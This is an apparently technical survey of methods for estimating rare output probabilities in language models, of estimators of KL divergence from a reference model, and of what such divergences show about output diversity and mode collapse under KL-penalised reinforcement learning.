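*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two ways of finding a good Q automatically. The rare output was a single token at temperature 0. Both methods are designed to raise that token's *logit*, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) works in batches:

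1. Draw a batch of inputs and calculate the gradient of the target's logit. This approximates how much each possible token at each position would raise the logit.
2. Average the gradients to get a score sᵢ(v) for token v at position i.
3. Make helpful tokens more likely by setting Qᵢ(v) proportional to Dᵢ(v) exp(sᵢ(v)/T), where T controls the strength of the change.
4. Draw the next batch from Q, calculate the weighted estimate and update the scores. After 256 batches, average the estimates.

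ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can fail if the target appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each replacement using a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to D(x) exp(logit(x)/T).

### Extrapolating from logits and activations

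The other two methods don't need an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit is below the highest one, fits a normal distribution to this gap and uses it to estimate how often the gap closes. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to fall five standard deviations below its average to close, which has a probability of 0.00003%. A heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) gives 0.07%, about 2,300 times as much. Ordinary samples contain little information about which tail is right.

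Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and counts how many produce the target output. The estimate is valid only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

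Wu and Hilton compared the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish text, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion inputs to get reference probabilities and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had a budget of roughly 65,536 model calls. The loss for an estimate p̂ was

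p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first replaced every estimate p̂ with a·p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. The table shows average losses, including a baseline that uses the best single estimate for all targets.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
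|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation at all three sizes, though its errors were still large. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability.

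### A scoring rule that allows zeros

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment with a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. It also hides failures, since a method that always returned zero would get the same score as the best constant estimate. They find that, without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets and QLD tends to overestimate their probabilities.

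Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss needs no adjustment:

L = p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. With ε = 0 and α = 2, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With ε = 0 and α = 1.5, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 3.0. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, so an honest estimate has the lowest expected loss.

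The penalty for an estimate of zero, however, depends heavily on ε. At the value Parulekar and Liu use for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Multilevel splitting* writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often random prompts lead to extremely long replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest 10% of replies to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 492 tokens. The researchers made small changes to the prompts behind those replies, keeping only changes that still gave at least 492 tokens. The longest 10% of the new replies had at least 1,022 tokens, and the longest 10% of the next set, made the same way, had at least 2,243. In the last set, 23.3%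 reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.0233%, from 3,700 calls.

This probability depends on the prompt distribution, which Eshra and colleagues built from the token embeddings of a second model. For one target model, switching the second model changed the estimate from 54.5% to 0.9%. The Claude result also reflects both sources of chance, because the prompts were random and the replies were sampled under the provider's default settings. In four tests on open models, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

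Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and keeps the 40% for which the target's logit is closest to being the highest. It copies these, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats until the target's logit is the highest. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark after fixing a bug in QLD. The table shows the average loss with α = 1.5.

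| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The ranking of the two families is now reversed, with importance sampling far behind. The size of the gap is partly arbitrary because it depends on the penalty assigned to estimates of zero. The better scores aren't good either, since a loss of 28 corresponds to an estimate about 250 times too high. With α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD beats GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate.

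The reference probabilities are also uncertain, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently.

GA-AMLS also depends on an assumed tail, because its random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations. In a test on 12 hexadecimal targets, a normal distribution gave 11 estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low, while the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu chose gave one.

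### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

To estimate how often a policy π gives a rare kind of reply to a fixed prompt, importance sampling draws replies from a second policy ρ and weights them by π(y | x)/ρ(y | x). If the rare reply is one that compares time to a candle, ρ could be the same model with an added request to mention candles. For ρ, Angell and colleagues used versions of each model that gave harmful replies more often. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. However, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000. The weights can also become extreme for long replies because the ratios multiply over tokens.

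An estimate for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would reply harmfully about one time in a million. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the rate to 19%.

Liu and colleagues use splitting to estimate the chance of rare replies to a fixed prompt. Their method extends many partial replies by a few tokens, groups them by hidden states or by a score for the rare property, and copies some while dropping others. Each copy's weight is a share of its group's probability, so the total weight of the rare replies at the end is an unbiased estimate of their probability, however the replies are grouped.

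They tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples per run, the best-performing grouping gave an estimate of zero in 2.9% of runs, compared with 91.2% for random grouping and an expected 84% for direct sampling. But single estimates still varied widely, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The reference probability came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so small differences in accuracy between the methods mean little.

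Logit and activation extrapolation are harder to adapt. The activations at the end of a fixed prompt are identical for every sample, so there is no distribution to fit. They vary later in the reply, but a meaning class usually depends on the whole reply. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested outputs longer than one token.

### Estimates and guarantees

GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS give estimates without a certified upper or lower bound, because the samples do not establish that the methods' assumptions about the tail or independence hold. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as risk estimation, not certification.

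An estimate can also have a small standard error and still be wrong. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for importance sampling on models that fail 0.01% to 0.1% of the time. The standard error measures how much the sampled weights vary, so it doesn't account for failures among inputs that the search never reached. In the code example, a run that misses every relevant code gives an estimate of zero with an estimated standard error of zero.

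Unbiased methods do provide a certified lower bound. An estimate that is never negative and averages to p can exceed 20p in at most 5% of runs, since otherwise its average would be above p. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at least a twentieth of the estimate, so an estimate of 4 per million gives a lower bound of 0.2 per million. This applies to ITGIS, importance sampling with a fixed ρ and the method of Liu and colleagues, if the investigator doesn't pick the highest of several runs and the judge is correct.

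For a fixed prompt, a single example gives a lower bound on the probability of its meaning class without any statistics. If someone finds the reply "Time is a candle" by any means, all replies with that meaning together are at least as probable as that exact text.

Tight upper bounds remain difficult to get. In the 222 design, half of the draws come from the original distribution, so each draw has at least a p/2 chance of a hit. By the zero-count bound, 1,000 draws without a hit put that chance below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so p is below 0.6%. This limit is twice what 1,000 ordinary draws would give, and more than 1,000 times the true value.

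## Estimating divergence from a reference model

The weights in importance sampling are ratios between the probabilities that two models give to the same text. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of such a ratio. For an output y to prompt x, the log ratio is

d(y) = ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)

and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of d(y) over outputs drawn from the policy π. Like an output's log probability, d(y) is a sum with one term per token. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the average of the term at position t is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

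kₜ = Σ π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ln [π(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π₀(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The divergence over whole outputs is therefore the average, over outputs that the policy writes, of Σ kₜ. No kₜ is negative, so a length limit that cuts outputs short can only lower the total.

### Reverse and forward

KL divergence is not symmetric. In most of the literature on language models, the *reverse* direction is KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the policy's outputs, and the *forward* direction is KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's outputs. Suppose a policy completes "Time is a" with "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10% of the time, while the reference model uses each half the time. The reverse divergence is then 0.37 nats and the forward divergence is 0.51 nats.

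Training logs usually report the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), because reinforcement learning already produces outputs from the policy. Writing out the formula is safer than relying on the name, since *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π₀ ‖ π). The reverse divergence is infinite if the policy can give an output that the reference model can't, and the forward divergence is infinite in the opposite case. A policy with top-p truncation therefore usually has an infinite forward divergence from an untruncated base model.

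### What the calculation needs

Estimating the divergence requires probabilities from both models for the same outputs. The reference model has to score text it didn't generate, so an interface that returns probabilities only for a model's own replies is not enough. To estimate the divergence in the reverse direction, the outputs must come from the policy, with the same sampling settings used to compute the probabilities.

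The per-token formula also needs a shared tokenizer, which a base model and its post-trained versions usually have. If the tokenizers differ, an investigator can compute the whole text's total log-probability under each model and subtract one from the other. The result is approximate because a text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the usual calculation counts only one.

Both models should also get the prompt in the same format, because any effect of a different format would count towards the divergence.

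### Three estimators

Suppose three outputs have log ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The *plain Monte Carlo estimator* is their average, 0.40 nats. It is unbiased, but an output has a negative log ratio when it is more likely under the reference model than under the policy, so the estimate can be negative even though the true divergence can't.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed an alternative that is never negative:

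d(y) + e^(−d(y)) − 1

For the three outputs this gives 0.107, 0.021 and 0.307, an average of about 0.14. This estimate is also unbiased if the policy can produce everything the reference model can, because the added term e^(−d(y)), which is the ratio π₀/π, then averages exactly 1 over the policy's outputs. In this sample it averages 0.74, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.40 and 0.14. Three outputs are too few to tell which estimate is closer to the true divergence.

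The river and thief example shows how both can be right on average. The table includes a biased squared version, d(y)²/2, which Schulman also describes.

| Estimator | If the output is "river" (90%) | If it is "thief" (10%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Schulman's | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Squared | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

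Whether Schulman's estimator reduces the noise depends on how far apart the models are. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table shows each estimator's standard deviation for a single sample, as a multiple of the true divergence. The last row applies the same formulas to a larger divergence.

| True divergence (nats) | Plain | Schulman's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 |
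| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 6.76 | 0.54 | 128 |

For nearly identical models, Schulman's estimator needs about 200 samples to reach a relative error of 10%, while the plain estimator needs 40,000. When the divergence is 6.76 nats, Schulman's estimator is useless and the plain one needs about 30 samples.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a third estimator, which replaces each token's sampled log ratio with its exact average kₜ and adds these averages along the output. This *Rao–Blackwellized* estimator is named after a standard statistical technique for reducing variance, and is the counterpart of summing exact next-token entropies. It is unbiased and never negative, and in the river example it gives 0.37 every time.

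The Rao–Blackwellized estimator can have higher variance than the plain one, although Amini and colleagues state a theorem that it never does. The earlier policy writes "slow" 75% of the time, followed equally often by "river", "tide" or "glacier", and otherwise writes "quick thief". Suppose the reference model chooses either adjective and then any of the four nouns with equal probability. Every phrase the policy can write has a probability of 25% under the policy and 12.5% under the reference model, so the plain estimator always gives the exact answer, 0.69. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives 0.42 after "slow" and 1.52 after "quick", a standard deviation of 0.48. Exact averages reduce the noise at each token, but the proof doesn't handle the correlations between tokens correctly. In practice the Rao–Blackwellized estimator usually helps, but as with entropy, it is worth computing both.

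### Cost and partial vocabularies

As with entropy, exact averages require the full next-token distributions, here from both models. Amini and colleagues find that using them doesn't change the order of the running time, because the models compute them anyway. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the distributions for a single 1,000-token output take about 0.8 gigabytes per model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Someone who only wants to estimate the divergence can add each position's contribution to a running total and discard its distributions, but training requires keeping more in memory.

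Many systems therefore store probabilities for only the likeliest tokens. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), production systems typically keep at most 20, along with the total probability of the rest. Suppose the policy gives its two likeliest tokens 45% each and the reference model gives the same two tokens 30% each. Treating all other tokens as one gives a KL divergence of 0.23 nats, which can't exceed the exact value because merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence. Dropping the other tokens gives 0.36, which may be too high. Rescaling the two tokens to add up to 1 gives zero, because both models then assign each token 50%. According to *KL for a KL* (2026), training on rescaled distributions also changes what the training optimizes.

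Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, avoid this bias by computing the terms for the k most likely tokens exactly, then sampling one of the remaining tokens and weighting its term by the remaining tokens' total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any k.

### An experiment with film reviews

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The reference model was a version fine-tuned on film reviews, and the policy was the same model after preference training for positive reviews. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from real reviews and drew 4,000 outputs for each. The table shows the average estimate over all prompts and its standard deviation at different numbers of outputs per prompt.

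| Estimator | Estimate | 1 output | 5 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator has about half the variance of the plain one, so it needs about half as many outputs for the same precision. All these errors are small because each estimate is averaged over 512 prompts. For one output to a single prompt, the plain estimator's typical error would be about √512 times as large, or 3.6 nats.

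Schulman's estimator did far worse, and Amini and colleagues find that its variance can be unbounded for some prompts. This happens because the reference model often writes negative reviews and the policy almost never does. Suppose such a review has a probability of 10% under the reference model and 0.001% under the policy, a ratio of 10,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing it, and the estimate is then 0.1 nats too low on average. If the sample contains the review once, it adds about 10 nats to the estimate.

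Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability, but outputs missing from the sample could also explain it. The estimate is 0.48 below the plain one, so the ratio π₀/π must have averaged 0.52 in the sample instead of its expected value of 1. This happens when the outputs with the largest ratios are too rare to appear.

This test applied Schulman's formula to whole outputs. Reinforcement learning software usually applies it to each token and adds up the results. The sum is also unbiased and varies much less. For example, if the reference model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the policy's probability, the whole-output ratio and the resulting estimate are both about 13,800, while the per-token estimates add up to 0.47. A single token with an extreme ratio can still dominate the sum.

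### Estimators in reinforcement learning

Most recent work on these estimators is about training, where a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the policy near the reference model. An estimator can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction during training, because changing the policy alters both the log ratio of each output and how often the policy gives that output. Software that differentiates the estimate for a fixed set of outputs captures only the change in the log ratios.

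Tang and Munos show that differentiating the plain estimator gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating Schulman's estimator gives the gradient of the forward divergence, at least for a single token. Differentiating the biased squared estimator gives the correct gradient of the reverse divergence. The choice of penalty made little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and it stayed close to the reference model. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start, differentiating Schulman's estimator barely reduced the reverse divergence.

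In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and compared two ways of applying the penalty. They either subtracted the estimate from the reward, as a fixed number, or put it in the loss, where the software differentiates it. The plain estimator was stable in the reward, where its gradient is correct, but often unstable in the loss. Schulman's estimator was stable in the loss but led to partial or complete collapse in the reward. Of the two stable options, the plain estimator in the reward gave better models. For Qwen, it scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain.

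Researchers disagree about whether the penalty should cover the whole output. Tang and Munos sped up imitation by accounting for how each token affects later divergence, while Zhang and Ba argue that long reasoning traces need a separate penalty for each token. In Zhang and Ba's tests on questions that require web search, a method with a whole-output penalty averaged 10.6% accuracy, and one with a per-token penalty averaged 31.2%. These tests compared complete training methods, so they are weak evidence about the penalty alone.

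A logged value can therefore correctly estimate the reverse divergence even if the penalty acted on the forward divergence or had no effect on average. To tell which divergence the penalty acted on, an investigator needs to know which estimator the penalty used and whether the penalty was part of the reward or the loss.

### Common errors and how they show

As with entropy, sampling with truncation but scoring without it gives an estimate that is wrong for both the truncated and the untruncated policy. In the earlier example with four possible next words, the policy gave river, thief, weaver and candle probabilities of 80%, 12%, 5% and 3%. If the reference model gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the divergence is 0.34 nats without truncation and 0.57 with the policy truncated at top-p 0.9. Sampling from the truncated policy but scoring with the untruncated probabilities gives 0.48. According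 to the documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function in PyTorch's machine-learning library, Schulman's estimator is unbiased only for tokens drawn from the distribution being scored. The error shows up as a gap between the plain estimate and the Rao–Blackwellized one that doesn't shrink with more samples. Here the plain estimate would approach 0.48, while the Rao–Blackwellized estimate from the full distributions would be 0.34.

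Outdated probabilities cause a similar problem. Amini and colleagues found that common training libraries correctly reweight outputs from an older version of the policy, but then use the older version's log ratio instead of the current one's. The resulting estimate is too low by the divergence between the new version and the old one, so the error grows with each update on the same outputs.

Another mistake is to compare an average per token with a total per output. *KDRL* (2025) averages over the tokens in the batch, whereas the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* sums the log ratios within each output. An average of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats for a 500-token output. If training then lengthens outputs to 1,000 tokens and lowers the average to 0.015, the total still rises to 15 nats. If two reported values differ by a factor close to the average output length, they are probably in different units.

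An average over prompts can hide a collapse on a few of them. If 95 prompts have a divergence of 0.5 nats and five have 30, the average is 2.0, the same as if every prompt had changed moderately. A mean far above the median suggests this has happened, and reading the outputs for the most extreme prompts is a way to check. One output per prompt isn't enough to identify those prompts. If the typical error from one output is 3.6 nats, as in the film-review test, reducing the error for a single prompt to 1 nat takes about 13 outputs.

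Chat formatting can inflate the divergence from a base model that never saw the template in training. If the policy ends every reply with an end-of-turn marker to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, the marker alone adds 13.8 nats to every output. A plot of the average log ratio by position will show a spike at the last token, and often another at the start of the reply. To check for this effect, one can rescore the same replies, giving the base model the prompt as plain text and leaving out the marker. If the divergence drops sharply, much of the original value came from the format.

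The reference model in a training log is often the model from which reinforcement learning started, which earlier training stages had already changed from the base model. Zhang and Ba instead use a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so the logged divergence could stay small while the policy moves far from its starting point. To find the divergence from the base model, an investigator has to score the final policy's outputs with the base model directly, because KL divergences from successive stages don't add up to the total.

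## What a divergence value shows about diversity

A KL divergence on its own doesn't show whether a policy has become more or less diverse. To see why, we can split the logarithm in its definition:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) ln π(y | x) − Σ π(y | x) ln π₀(y | x)

The first sum is minus the policy's entropy. The second, with its minus sign, is the policy's cross-entropy under the reference model, C, which is the average of minus the log probability that the reference model gives to the policy's outputs. This means that

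H(π) = C − KL(π ‖ π₀)

A policy with a given KL divergence from the reference model can have high entropy, if it often gives outputs that are unlikely under that model, or low entropy, if it sticks to the likely ones.

### Total collapse can be a small move

Suppose a reference model gives one answer 90% of the time and nine others equally often the rest of the time. The table compares it with four policies.

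| Policy | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 | 1.7 |
| Always the common answer | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | 1 |
| Common answer 74%, others equally often | 1.25 | 0.105 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| All ten answers equally often | 4.06 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Always the same rare answer | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 1 |

The policy that always gives the common answer has lost all its diversity, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.105 nats. The policy that gives all ten answers equally often has a divergence almost 17 times as large. The policy in the third row has the same divergence as the policy that always gives the common answer, but its effective number is almost twice the reference model's.

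The policy's log probabilities, which are needed to calculate the KL divergence, also give the entropy over texts, so it makes sense to report both. The KL divergence alone is enough to determine the entropy only if the reference model gives n answers equally often. The cross-entropy is then always ln n, so the entropy is ln n minus the KL divergence.

With longer outputs, the KL divergence over texts is the divergence over meaning classes plus the average divergence in wording within a class. Suppose a reference model compares time to a river in 80% of its replies. A policy that drops every other metaphor but keeps the same distribution of wording among the river replies has a KL divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A change in format, such as a new end-of-turn marker, can add far more divergence without affecting the ideas.

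Gains in accuracy also increase the divergence. If a base model is right 20% of the time and a policy is always right, with the same relative probabilities among the correct answers, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 1.61 nats, even though the correct answers are just as diverse as before.

### Selecting the best of several outputs

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them with a reward and returns the best one. Researchers usually take the KL divergence of the resulting policy to be

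ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula assumes that no two outputs tie and that each output has a tiny probability. An output that scores higher than a share u of the reference model's outputs then becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives the formula. It depends only on how outputs rank, so it is the same whatever the reward measures.

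Suppose the reference model uses ten metaphors equally often, each in many different wordings, and that n is 16. If the reward depends only on the quality of the wording, and that quality is unrelated to the metaphor, all ten metaphors stay equally likely. If the reward depends first on the metaphor, and on the wording only to break ties, the highest-ranked metaphor is selected whenever it appears among the 16 draws. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81.5%, and the effective number of metaphors falls from 10 to 1.8.

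The KL divergence over texts is 1.84 nats in both cases. Over metaphors it is zero in the first case and 1.73 nats in the second, so measuring over meaning classes distinguishes the cases. Reversing the direction of the divergence over texts does not distinguish them, because the forward divergence is 12.2 nats for both rewards. This value comes from the formula n − 1 − ln n, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives as a bound.

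Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence of a best-of-n policy from its reference model is an upper bound. In their example, the reference model gives two outputs equally often, and one has a higher reward. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. With n = 16, the lower-reward output appears on average once in 65,536 replies, so the policy has almost completely collapsed to a single output. They also show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely output. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts but can be far off for short answers.

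### What a small divergence guarantees

If the KL divergence from the reference model is sufficiently small, the model spreads its outputs over different meanings in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. Grouping outputs into classes can never increase the divergence, so an upper limit on the divergence over texts also holds over classes of meaning, however the investigator defines them.

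*Pinsker's inequality* turns this into a limit on probabilities. For any set of outputs A,

|π(A) − π₀(A)| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence between two output distributions is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any set of outputs differs between them by at most 0.1. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a training method for diffusion models, uses this inequality as a diversity guarantee for the forward divergence and contrasts it with training based on the reverse divergence. But the inequality also holds for the reverse divergence, because the difference in probabilities is the same whichever distribution comes first.

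If a model's KL divergence from the reference is below −ln(1 − q), the model can't have completely lost a class of outputs with reference probability q. The way to remove the class with the least divergence is to drop it and scale up the probability of every other output by the same factor, 1/(1 − q). Every remaining output then has a log ratio of −ln(1 − q), so the KL divergence has the same value. For a class with a reference probability of 5%, the threshold is only 0.051 nats.

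The table shows how quickly these guarantees weaken. The last column comes from calculating the smallest divergence that would reduce a class from 50% to a given share.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest change in any probability (Pinsker) | Share of the reference model's probability that may have vanished | Lowest possible share for a class that had 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 points | 2% | 40% |
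| 0.1 | 22 points | 10% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 39% | 5% |
| 1.84 (best of 16) | 96 points | 84% | 0 |
| 6.76 (film reviews) | No limit | 99.9% | 0 |

The last row gives the value from the film-review test by Amini and colleagues. A model with that divergence could have lost almost everything the reference model used to write. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at 2 nats or more, and a 500-token reply reaches 2 nats at an average of 0.004 nats per token.

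Knowing how diverse the reference model is makes a larger divergence more informative. If its most common meaning class has probability c, the cross-entropy over classes is at least −ln c, and the identity then gives

effective number ≥ exp(−KL)/c

For the ten equally likely metaphors, c is 10%, so a divergence of 1.84 nats guarantees an effective number of at least 1.6. The true value was 1.8 when the reward ranked the metaphors, so the bound can be close. If the most common class had a probability of 1%, the same divergence would guarantee an effective number of at least 16. At 6.76 nats, the bound is useful only if every class has a probability below about 0.1%.

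Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt, so diversity can collapse on a few prompts even when the average divergence over many prompts is small. The bounds also require an upper limit on the true divergence, and an estimate from samples may not provide one because it can be too low.

### How a KL penalty affects diversity

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty in reinforcement learning protects diversity or destroys it. The usual objective is to maximize

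E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest possible value is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an exact identity showing that maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). If training succeeds completely, the policy is therefore exactly as diverse as π*.

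Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 80% of its outputs and to a thief in 20%, and the thief comparison receives 0.1 more reward.

| Penalty strength β | River | Thief | Effective number | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% | 1.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 1.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 1.00 | 1.61 |

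As the penalty weakens, the KL divergence keeps rising, while the best policy first becomes more diverse than the reference model and then collapses. If the river had the higher reward instead, diversity would fall from the start.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This protects richness, but an answer with a nonzero probability can still be so rare that hardly any user would see it, like the river in the last row.

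Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two replies. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both replies equally often, the best policy gives the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

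GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion from the ratio between two answers:

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other when β = 0.001, reportedly a common value.

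These calculations are correct, but they are evidence that the penalty is often too weak to prevent collapse, not that it causes collapse. Without any penalty, the best policy would give only the answer with the highest reward. Slocum and colleagues also make a better objection, that β controls two things at once. By the entropy identity, the penalty term equals βH(π) − βC, so it favors both high entropy and answers that are likely under the reference model. Increasing β to get more entropy therefore also pulls the policy towards the reference model's biases.

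Slocum and colleagues therefore use a separate coefficient for each part, αH(π) − βC. With α = 1 and a neutral reference model, the best policy in their example gives the preferred reply 80% of the time, which matches the share of the population that prefers it. They trained Mistral 7B this way and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor. After ordinary preference training, the stories often reused the same name for the doctor. Setting α to twice β gave more varied stories, with fewer garbled words than raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, though quality still fell at high values of α. Matching the preference data exactly may not be desirable, since raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time and much of this disagreement was probably noise.

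### Experiments that favor the penalty

In several experiments, models trained with a KL penalty kept more diversity than models trained with a weaker penalty or none. In *SuperHF* (2023), a LLaMA model trained without a penalty produced completions that were very similar to each other. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, the similarity between completions stayed almost the same as the base model's, and the reward was only slightly lower. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), increasing the KL coefficient had a larger effect on diversity than raising the sampling temperature during training.

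Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a 100-node graph, where they could check every valid answer. They rewarded any correct path and counted the different correct paths in 100 samples for each pair of endpoints. Without a penalty on divergence from the reference model, the count kept falling even after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model gave only one path per pair. With the penalty, the model kept many paths but had lower training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased the number of paths and reduced accuracy further.

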